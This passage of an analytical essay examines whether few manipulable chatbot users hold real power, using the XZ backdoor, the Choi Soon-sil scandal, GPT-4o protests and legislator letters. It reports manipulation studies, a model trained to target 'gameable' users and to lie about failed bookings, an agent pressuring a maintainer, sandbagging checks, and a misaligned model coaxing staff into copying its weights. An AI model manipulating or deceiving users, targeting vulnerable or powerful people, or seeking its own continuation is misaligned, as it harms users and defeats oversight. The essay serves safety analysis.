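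None of the three filters in the small-overlap argument protected Collin. No employer had selected him, no investigator had vetted him, and his lack of time made him welcome a helper. He also doesn't seem to have been gullible. He judged a colleague by the quality of their work, which is sensible but is also how deference usually begins. No second person had the standing to refuse, so c was close to 1 for the decision to share control.

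Andres Freund, a developer outside the project, discovered the backdoor in late March 2024, about five weeks after its release. By then it had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used kinds of Linux.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which an AI agent invented identities and used them to press a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer rejected the code. The institute had given the agent internet access and turned off some safety filters, and the institute is unsure how far the agent believed it was dealing with real people.

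Human attackers have failed at this too. *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering*, by Ginn and Arasaratnam, describes a series of emails to the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts JavaScript software projects. The emails, sent under several names, asked the foundation to make the sender or senders maintainers of a popular project, supposedly to fix urgent but unspecified security flaws. The foundation gave nobody access, and its staff noticed a similar pattern at two projects it doesn't host.

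These applicants wanted straight away what Jia Tan had spent over a year earning. They also wrote to a council with security policies, so no tired individual had to decide alone. Many projects have no such council. Ginn and Arasaratnam say that small teams or single developers maintain many JavaScript projects, and that the companies depending on them give very little back.

People like Collin raise q, but they could matter more than their numbers suggest because their R and c may both be higher than those of office-holders. The estimate then needs a separate term for each group:

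expected number of harmful acts = N × p × (q₁ × R₁ × c₁ + q₂ × R₂ × c₂)

In the ChatGPT example, 0.07% of 1.2 billion users are susceptible. If the 12,000 people with leverage are all office-holders, with R and c both at 0.1, they contribute 0.084 to the total. Another 1,200 people whom nobody selects or vets, with R at 1 and c at 0.5, would contribute 0.42, five times as much from a group one-tenth the size. The values of R and c are invented, and a rate of possible psychosis or mania has little to do with a case like Collin's. But the ratio between the groups doesn't depend on p, and it shows how a few overlooked people could account for most of the total.

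### Friends and spouses

Choi Soon-sil had been a friend of Park Geun-hye for decades when Park became president of South Korea in 2013. Choi held no public office. In March 2017 the Constitutional Court unanimously removed Park, mainly because of what she had let Choi do.

The court found that from January 2013 to April 2016, a presidential secretary passed Choi confidential papers, including reports on appointments and notes for a meeting with the US secretary of state. It also found that Choi edited documents, adjusted the president's schedule and recommended people for public posts. These findings are in the opinion that the acting chief justice read out, translated by a lawyer who blogs as TK (TK (2017), in *The Impeachment Opinion, Annotated*). One of the people Choi recommended became minister of culture, according to Kim (2018), in *Korean Constitutional Court and Constitutionalism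 in Political Dynamics*.

Park also had an aide arrange for large companies to put 77.4 billion won into two foundations. She and Choi then decided how to run them, and the donors had no say. Both foundations did business with Choi's companies. Choi pleaded not guilty, but South Korea's Supreme Court later upheld her 18-year prison sentence (The Japan Times, 2020). It also upheld a 20-year sentence for Park.

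Other claims remained unproven. The justices found too little evidence that Park had punished two culture ministry officials for getting in the way of Choi's profits. Choi's father had led a quasi-religious movement, and there were stories, which the court did not rely on, that Park had fallen for a cult or allowed shamanist rituals in the presidential palace. BBC's *South Korea's Park denies following cult as scandal continues* (2016) reports that Park denied both on television but admitted that she had "put too much faith in a personal relationship".

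The court established that a friend could direct money, jobs and a president's attention for years. It did not identify a law or a foreign policy decision that Choi brought about. Her case is strong evidence that someone can gain leverage through friendship with a president, but weaker evidence that a friend can talk a president into something drastic.

The usual checks had little evidence to act on. Officials received instructions from the president or her aides, which carried her authority even if they came from Choi. Park hid Choi's role and denied it when asked, which the court said had kept the National Assembly and the press from checking her. Park was out of office less than five months after journalists reported in October 2016 that Choi had received presidential documents. Those institutions could stop Choi's influence once they knew about it, but by then it had lasted more than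 three years.

Joan Quigley's influence on the Reagans is much harder to establish. According to a PBS obituary, Nancy Reagan began consulting Quigley, a San Francisco astrologer, after a gunman shot President Reagan in 1981. Quigley advised her on dates for presidential trips and news conferences. The president knew, and by his wife's account he told her to go ahead if it made her feel better.

Accounts conflict on whether Quigley influenced anything beyond dates. Donald Regan, a former White House chief of staff, wrote that the Reagans had cleared "virtually every major move and decision" with an astrologer (quoted by the Hoover Institution). Quigley later said that her advice had extended to diplomacy, Cold War politics and the timing of the president's cancer surgery (Los Angeles Times, 2014). Both Reagans denied basing any policy or decision on astrology, according to The Independent's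 *Joan Quigley*.

Everyone in this dispute had a reason to distort the story. Regan blamed the First Lady for his removal, Quigley was promoting a memoir, and the Reagans were embarrassed. Their claims also differ less than they appear to, because an astrologer can approve the date of a summit without deciding what the president will say there. The safest conclusion is that Quigley influenced the timing of some events. Even that gave someone outside the government unusual knowledge of the president's movements.

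In her memoir, which The Paris Review quotes, Nancy Reagan described astrology as a way of coping with her fear after the 1981 shooting that nearly killed her husband. Her account fits what the earlier sections found about episodes. A background check before the shooting could not have found that fear. She may have had no delusion, only a frightening problem and an adviser who was always willing to talk about it, a role a chatbot could easily take.

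Counting confidants enlarges the group a manipulator could use, though a confidant has leverage only if the powerful person listens. Suppose each of the 12,000 people with leverage has five close confidants who use ChatGPT and are as susceptible as the public. We would then expect 42 of the 60,000 confidants to be susceptible. If one in ten of them gets the powerful friend or spouse to act, we would expect 4.2 harmful acts through confidants.

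The indirect figure of 4.2 people is half the 8.4 in the direct overlap at R = 1. If powerful people are a tenth as susceptible as the public, the direct overlap falls to 0.84, while the indirect figure stays at 4.2. Selection and vetting may therefore protect a minister well but leave most of the danger in place, because her husband was not selected for sound judgment about chatbots.

The one-in-ten figure is a guess, and the true figure probably depends on how the confidant has been affected. If a senator's brother starts describing messages from a conscious machine, she is more likely to call a doctor than to change her vote. If he has only picked up a plausible false claim from his AI assistant, she may repeat it the next day without asking where it came from.

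A manipulator also loses some control with each intermediary. Choi wanted money and Nancy Reagan wanted her husband safe, so an adviser to either of them would have had to work through those aims. If a system has a 30% chance of convincing a confidant, the confidant has a 30% chance of convincing the minister, and the minister has a 30% chance of getting a department to act, the whole chain works only 2.7% of the time. The chance is higher if all three consult the same system, because it can then support the story at every step.

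### A crowd of customers

Some people have leverage only as a group. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users objected. Some had used GPT-4o for creative work, some liked its warmth, and some wrote as though they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers.

The reprieve lasted about six months. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February and said only about 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead.

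Almost none of these people would meet any sensible threshold for leverage. The formula for expected harm adds up what each person could do alone, so their total would be near zero. But if a company will reverse a decision once 20,000 subscribers complain, 20,000 people with no individual leverage can reverse it together. For crowds, the important number is how many people a system can move at once, which depends far more on p and N than on q.

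There is no public evidence that GPT-4o organized the protests, and customers have campaigned for discontinued products before. Still, these users asked for the same outcome that a model acting to stay in service would have pursued, and their attachment was enough to produce that result without any plan.

The protesters also won only a small concession in August. They were paying customers asking OpenAI to restore something it had sold a week earlier and could bring back quickly. By February there were presumably fewer of them, and OpenAI had given notice. A crowd that wanted a company to do something dangerous would face much more resistance, partly because it would have to make the demand in public, where everyone who disagreed would hear it too. So c is probably low for most of what a crowd could ask for.

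### Letters from strangers

A person without leverage can also try to use someone else's by approaching them. In 2025 a Danish student in his twenties, with no history of mental illness, developed a manic episode with delusions over about eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use. He believed he could help protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT encouraged the belief and urged him not to share it with people who didn't understand him.

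He acted on it by spending two days in the grounds of the national parliament, until the security service asked him to leave, and by contacting several prominent politicians. His family, who had noticed the change in him, took him to hospital the same day. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full time.

This man was susceptible but had almost no leverage. He tried to reach people who had plenty, and nothing suggests that any of them acted on his ideas. To affect a public decision, his belief would have had to get past several people who had no loyalty to the chatbot, including security officers, politicians' staff and his own relatives. His relatives helped him the most, though the chatbot had advised secrecy.

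A politician's office can usually recognize a letter from someone having a manic episode, but it would have more trouble with a calm, well-written letter from a chatbot. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested this in a field experiment, reported in *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023). In 2020 they sent more than 7,000 US state legislators letters on six policy issues, some written by students and others by GPT-3, a language model from that year.

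Legislators were about as likely to answer GPT-3's letters as the students' on three of the issues. On the other three, they answered GPT-3's letters less often, but only by about two percentage points on average. GPT-3 is very weak by current standards, so offices today would probably be no better at telling AI letters from human ones.

This shows that an AI system can pass as a constituent, which is much less than persuading a legislator. Replying takes little effort, and an aide may send the same reply to everybody who writes about guns. Kreps and Kriner measured replies, not votes. Still, legislators partly judge public opinion by their mail, so thousands of fake constituents could give them a false picture of what voters want even if no single letter changed anybody's mind.

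Most approaches from outside fail because a stranger has no record of being right and usually wants something. Important people also receive far more requests than they can grant, and they employ staff to turn most of them down. The outsiders who gained influence in these cases were no longer strangers by then. Jia Tan had spent months doing useful work, Choi had decades of friendship, and Quigley had the First Lady's confidence. For someone with no such history, c is tiny.

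It may not be tiny enough if approaches become very cheap. Suppose that an aide passes on one letter in 100 and that the politician acts on one in 100 of those. Each letter then has a one in 10,000 chance of working. With k independent letters:

chance that at least one works = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^k

A hundred letters would have about a 1% chance of at least one success, and 10,000 letters about a 63% chance. A person could hardly write 10,000 different letters, but an AI system could do it in an afternoon. It could also spend a year being helpful, as Jia Tan did, but on many projects at once.

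### The attempts nobody hears about

We know about Choi and Jia Tan because they gained influence. People rarely write about the friend whose advice a president ignored or keep track of the contributors whom maintainers turned down. Famous cases therefore show that people without office can reach power, but we can learn almost nothing from them about how often this happens.

Suppose XZ Utils were the only successful takeover of its kind. The success rate would be 10% if there had been ten serious attempts and 0.01% if there had been 10,000, but the story of Collin and Jia Tan would be the same in both cases. The OpenJS emails add a few failures to the count, but only because people were looking for suspicious requests after the XZ attack became public.

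The known cases are those that mattered and were discovered, so they also leave out successes that stayed hidden. Freund found the backdoor, but a better-hidden one might still be in use, and a confidant whose influence no newspaper reported would not appear in any court's findings.

Each attempt can also make the next less likely to succeed, because maintainers learn from it. Ginn and Arasaratnam published their alert within weeks of the XZ discovery, with a list of warning signs such as endorsements from unknown accounts and a false sense of urgency. A maintainer who has read it is harder to fool in that way than Collin was in 2022. An attacker who tries the same approach on 10,000 projects also gives 10,000 people the chance to recognize it and warn the rest.

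## What would a developer have to show about the overlap?

A developer whose safety case relies on the overlap being small needs evidence about its users as well as its model. It would have to define which users have leverage, establish upper limits on c and on R for those users, and show that both limits still hold when the models or their uses change.

How low the limits must be depends on the claim. Suppose OpenAI wanted to claim a less than 1% chance that any manipulated user with leverage gets a harmful act past the checks in a given week. In the ChatGPT example, the expected overlap at R = 1 is 8.4 people, so R × c would have to be below about 0.0012. Even if R were 0.1, the checks could let through no more than about one harmful act in 84.

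A developer could collect some of the evidence about the overlap fairly easily, but could get the rest only by prying into its customers' lives.

| What the developer must show | Data it probably has | Data it could collect | What privacy would probably rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has leverage | Account type, and the sector of business customers | Voluntary surveys about what users can authorize | A list of powerful users compiled from their chats |
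| R is low | Rates of possible psychosis and emotional attachment among all users | Experiments on professionals who consent | Scoring individual officials for vulnerability |
| c is low | Very little, because the checks belong to other organizations | Drills in organizations that agree to them | Searching customers' records for acts that got through |
| Both stay low | Test results for each new model | Repeated surveys and drills | Tracking named people for years without their consent |

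### Finding the people with leverage

Account type is the obvious place to start. A developer usually knows which organization pays for a business account and can tell whether it is, for example, a bank or a bakery. But a founder, a minister's husband or a volunteer who maintains widely used software may use a personal subscription that looks like everybody else's.

The developer could survey users about what they can do without anyone's approval, such as move $1 million or change the software on other people's computers. This would work badly if the threshold for leverage were very high. If one user in 100,000 has leverage, a survey of a million users would reach about ten of them. If one respondent in 1,000 wrongly said yes, by mistake or as a joke, there would be about 1,000 false answers alongside those ten.

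Using people's chats to guess who has leverage has the same problem. Suppose a classifier recognizes 90% of the 12,000 ChatGPT users with leverage and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 12 million people, and only 10,800 of them, or about one in 1,100, would have leverage.

For office-holders, it would be easier to start outside the company. Lists of legislators, senior officials and directors of large companies are public, so a researcher could ask a random sample of these people whether and how they use chatbots, without anyone having to read their chats. This would still miss the confidants and volunteers, who aren't on any list.

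A file that recorded both leverage and vulnerability would also be dangerous to keep, because a thief or a misaligned model with access to the company's data could use it to pick the best people to manipulate. The developer would do better to publish totals without ever compiling a list of names.

### Putting a limit on R

Simply counting cases won't work for delusion. With p at 0.07%, R = 0.1 means 0.007% of people with leverage are susceptible. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that, a researcher would have to examine about 43,000 people with leverage and find no cases, but the example has only 12,000. Examining all of them would show how many were susceptible that week, but would be much weaker evidence about the following year.

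A lower threshold for leverage would give the developer enough people to sample. If one user in 1,000 qualifies, there are 1.2 million of them. But the developer would then have to assume that what holds for department heads and systems administrators also holds for heads of government, and the bell-curve example gave reason to distrust that kind of extrapolation.

Deference is much easier to study because it is probably common. Suppose 10% of ordinary users would act on a planted false recommendation, and the developer hopes that only 5% of professionals would. An experiment with about 435 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Professional bodies could recruit volunteers, who would agree beforehand to be tested without knowing which recommendations were false.

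Volunteers may be unusual, and a minister is less likely to volunteer than an accountant. An experimenter can't ethically try to talk anyone into sabotage, and even a large experiment can easily miss a few people who respond very strongly. But a developer could estimate R for deference sooner than the other values of R, and the small-overlap argument looks weakest for deference.

### Putting a limit on c

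The developer has little control over c, because other people run the checks around a general or a bank president. It also can't rely on written procedures, since examiners had judged Heartland's controls adequate the year before Hanes wired the money out.

Drills would be more informative. Many companies already send their own staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks. With an organization's consent, a developer could have its assistant recommend a harmless but improper payment and record whether a colleague stopped it. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 84 such payments would get through, the developer would need about 250 drills in which every payment was stopped.

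Those drills should include requests from the boss, since subordinates' reluctance to refuse mattered most at Heartland. They should also include colleagues who use the same assistant. An organization that agrees to all this probably has better checks than average, and a founder who answers to nobody would have no reason to sign up. The developer could limit its claim to customers who pass the drills, but then the claim wouldn't cover anyone using a personal account.

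### Google's manipulation study

The most relevant published work by a developer is *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). It tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Each study covered public policy, personal finance or health in one country. The studies did not measure how much highly susceptible people and people with leverage overlap.

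Participants gave an initial view, such as how they would divide a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one. About a third then read information cards that favoured one side, while the rest talked with Gemini for at least five turns. In one version, the researchers told Gemini to promote a side using specific manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it the same hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants gave their view again and could commit some of their bonus, a few pounds at most, to what they had chosen.

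These are the shares of participants who switched sides, among those who had initially disagreed with the side that Gemini or the cards promoted:

| Subject | Gemini told to manipulate | Gemini given only a goal | Information cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

In finance, Gemini also got more people to stake bonus money on their chosen strategy (62% and 60%, compared with 52% with the cards). In health, it did no better than the cards unless the researchers told it to manipulate. The health cards were much more persuasive than the finance ones, which may explain part of the contrast.

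On public policy, telling Gemini to manipulate people raised the share of its replies that used manipulative tactics from 8.8% to 30.3%, but barely changed how many people switched sides. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less change in people's beliefs. A developer therefore can't estimate how susceptible people are by counting manipulative phrases in its chat logs.

Akbulut and colleagues recruited participants through crowd-working platforms, where people do small online tasks for pay. The questionnaires covered attitudes to AI and skill in using it. Those in the finance studies also covered financial literacy and risk-taking, and those in the health studies covered health habits. None of the questionnaires covered occupation, seniority or wealth, so nobody can calculate R from the answers.

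A few participants may have had leverage. If one in 1,000 did, there would have been about ten across the nine studies. At the one-in-100,000 threshold, the expected number is 0.1, and probably lower in practice, because people with that much leverage, such as those who run banks, rarely do online tasks for a few pounds.

The researchers warn that results from one country may not apply in another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons. These comparisons pool people who talked to Gemini with people who only read cards, so they don't isolate Gemini's effect. Still, if a developer can't assume that British results apply in India, it has little reason to assume that results from crowd workers apply to cabinet ministers.

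### An inability argument about typical employees

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* describes in more detail what an inability argument would need. It covers a model that an AI company uses internally. The risk is that the model manipulates the company's own staff into raising its access privileges or copying its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to an outside server.

The argument can be direct or indirect. In the direct version, the developer shows that the model keeps failing in realistic tests where it needs to get an employee to do something improper. In the indirect version, the developer shows that the model lacks an ability that manipulation requires, such as understanding its own situation, planning over many steps or working out what other people believe. The paper recommends direct tests where possible, because the indirect version fails if a model can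 manipulate people without the missing ability.

Its example of a passing result is 99% confidence that the model succeeds at each task less than 0.1% of the time. A developer would need about 4,600 attempts at each task, with no successes, to show that.

For a public chatbot, this standard would be far too weak. A model could meet it and still be able to manipulate everyone in the most susceptible 0.07% of users, which is 840,000 people in the ChatGPT example. The standard may also be too weak inside a company. If a model approached each of 3,000 employees once, with a 0.1% chance of success each time, it would have about a 95% chance of succeeding with at least one. In the paper's example, an acceptable risk of a model copying itself out of the company is one in a million per year. To show that the risk is that low, a developer would need much stronger evidence than meeting this standard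 provides.

The paper also proposes that test subjects be representative of a typical employee. That makes sense for estimating an average, but the danger may come from unusual employees. The paper suggests that a small fraction of ambitious staff might compromise security for extreme personal gain, and a test on typical employees could easily include none of them.

Inside an AI company, it is harder to argue that the overlap is small. Many of the staff have some useful access, so q is high, and the developer would have to show that hardly any of them are susceptible. But its employees are also the easiest of the relevant populations for it to study, because it could test them with their consent and knows exactly what each of them can do.

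### When the model or its users change

Evidence about R and c goes out of date. Hegseth's decision to put leading models on the Pentagon's networks gave them many more users with leverage, and this required no retraining.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets capability levels at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm. Before the company releases a new frontier model, it tests whether the model has reached any of these levels. It repeats the full assessment for a later version if that version has important new abilities or performs much better, and if the change could undermine the case that the risk is acceptable. A change in who uses the model doesn't trigger the full assessment by itself, though the company says that it may revise a safety case in response to what it learns after release, and that the scale of a deployment affects the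 risk.

The framework has had a level for harmful manipulation since version 3.0, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in September 2025. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, enough that this could reasonably be expected to add to severe harm. The company calls the level exploratory and requires a safety case only once a model reaches it. The company doesn't address how much power the affected people have.

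The framework also treats manipulation as a form of misuse, in which people use a model to do harm. Its section on misalignment has a separate level for models that are stealthy and aware of their situation, but doesn't mention persuasion. The two risks call for different evidence because someone running a propaganda campaign needs to persuade many people, while a misaligned model may need to persuade only one.

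This difference affects the company's reasoning about security. The company recommends only moderate protection for the weights of a highly manipulative model, partly because harm from manipulation would develop slowly and society could defend itself against large-scale misuse. Both reasons are plausible for a propaganda campaign. The second amounts to a claim that c is low, which may not hold for a single treasurer who is manipulated into approving a payment the same afternoon.

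New models can also invalidate old tests by recognizing them. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* tested 11 openly available models on more than 1,000 scenarios and found signs of risky behaviour at rates from 14.45% to 72.72%. Newer generations did much better, which the paper suggests may be partly because they increasingly recognize tests. If so, a developer's estimate of the risk could fall while the risk stayed the same.

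*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* describes adding random noise to a model's parameters to check whether it is hiding an ability to manipulate. Noise should gradually worsen the performance of a model that lacks the ability. If the model gets better at manipulation instead, it was probably hiding what it could do.

### Models that single out vulnerable users

All the limits so far assume that a model treats everyone alike, so that susceptible people with leverage encounter a manipulative model only by chance. A 2024 experiment showed that ordinary training could lead a model to treat some people differently from others.

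In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, to get good ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as drugs or theft. Most rated the chatbot highly for sound advice, but a minority, whom the researchers called "gameable", rated it highly for encouraging them to give in. Another model wrote the users' backgrounds, which implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent.

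The researchers repeatedly trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations. Even when only 2% of the users were gameable, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Nobody had told it to look for vulnerable people. The result also held when the backgrounds didn't describe the gameable users as gullible.

On standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original. Running more of the same test questions wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the model misbehaved only when there were signs of a gameable user, and the questions contained none.

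The attempted remedies also worked poorly. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. In another setting, where a ticket-booking tool had failed, the model learned to tell users falsely that the booking had gone through. When the researchers filtered the worst conversations out of its training data, it stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip, which is harder to detect.

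Williams and colleagues used simulated users and a model that was small even for 2024. The simulated users fell into two distinct groups, while real people may be vulnerable only on one subject or on one bad night. The experiment shows that training can produce this kind of targeting, but not how often commercial training does.

A more recent study found a milder form of targeting in models that nobody had trained for it. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) tested 15 models as customer assistants, some of them with a hidden goal from the business that deployed them, such as selling a more expensive option. The nine open-source models pushed that outcome in 13.9% of cases without a goal, 54.1% with an openly worded goal, and 69.3% with an incentive.

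With the openly worded goal, the open-source models also exploited customers who mentioned distress 6.7 percentage points more often than similar customers who didn't, and customers who mentioned money trouble 10.4 points more often. They exploited customers who knew little about the product slightly less often, and having nobody to ask for advice made no difference, so not every kind of vulnerability made exploitation more likely. GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever pushed the goal (2.1% or less), so a limit a developer sets for one model may be badly wrong for another.

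### Recognizing a user's role

A recruiter needs to find susceptible people who also have leverage. The figures below use the ChatGPT example, with R = 1, and assume a system that approaches everyone who meets its criteria and succeeds with those who are susceptible.

| What the system can recognize | People it approaches | Approaches per success with someone who has leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Neither trait | 1.2 billion | 143 million |
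| Susceptibility only | 840,000 | 100,000 |
| Leverage only | 12,000 | about 1,430 |
| Both | 8.4 | 1 |

The system reaches the same 8.4 people in every row, but recognizing the traits lets it make far fewer approaches that somebody might notice and report. A system that recognized only susceptibility would manipulate 840,000 people, and the developer would probably hear about it within days, while one that recognized both traits might never be noticed. Cutting R to 0.1 would make the first three searches need ten times as many approaches per success. The last would still need only one, though there would be fewer people to find.

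A model could be able to recognize distress but not rank, or the reverse. It can detect distress from what people say about their lives and how they say it, while it would learn about rank from a job title, an email signature or uploaded documents. Training can also reward one ability and not the other. In the 2024 experiment, a good rating from a lonely student counted exactly as much as one from a minister, so training did not reward the model for identifying who held office. A model would gain from treating the minister differently only if it had a goal that she could advance and the student couldn't.

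Neither of these experiments tested whether models manipulate people differently depending on the person's role. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* lists adapting to a user's apparent authority as a warning sign, but its overall detection rates combine seven kinds of risk, so they don't show how often models adapt in this way. Current models can recognize a role when a user states it, but that doesn't show whether they would use it to manipulate someone.

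A developer could test this without data on real users. It would give a model a hidden goal, such as getting a security setting switched off, and run pairs of conversations that were identical except that one user was an intern and the other the head of security. Adding distress to half the conversations would show whether the model responds to role, to vulnerability or especially strongly to the combination. Scoring the results would be hard because a good assistant also talks differently to an intern than to a head of security. The developer would have to compare each pair with the same conversations run without the hidden goal, and count only the difference the goal produced.
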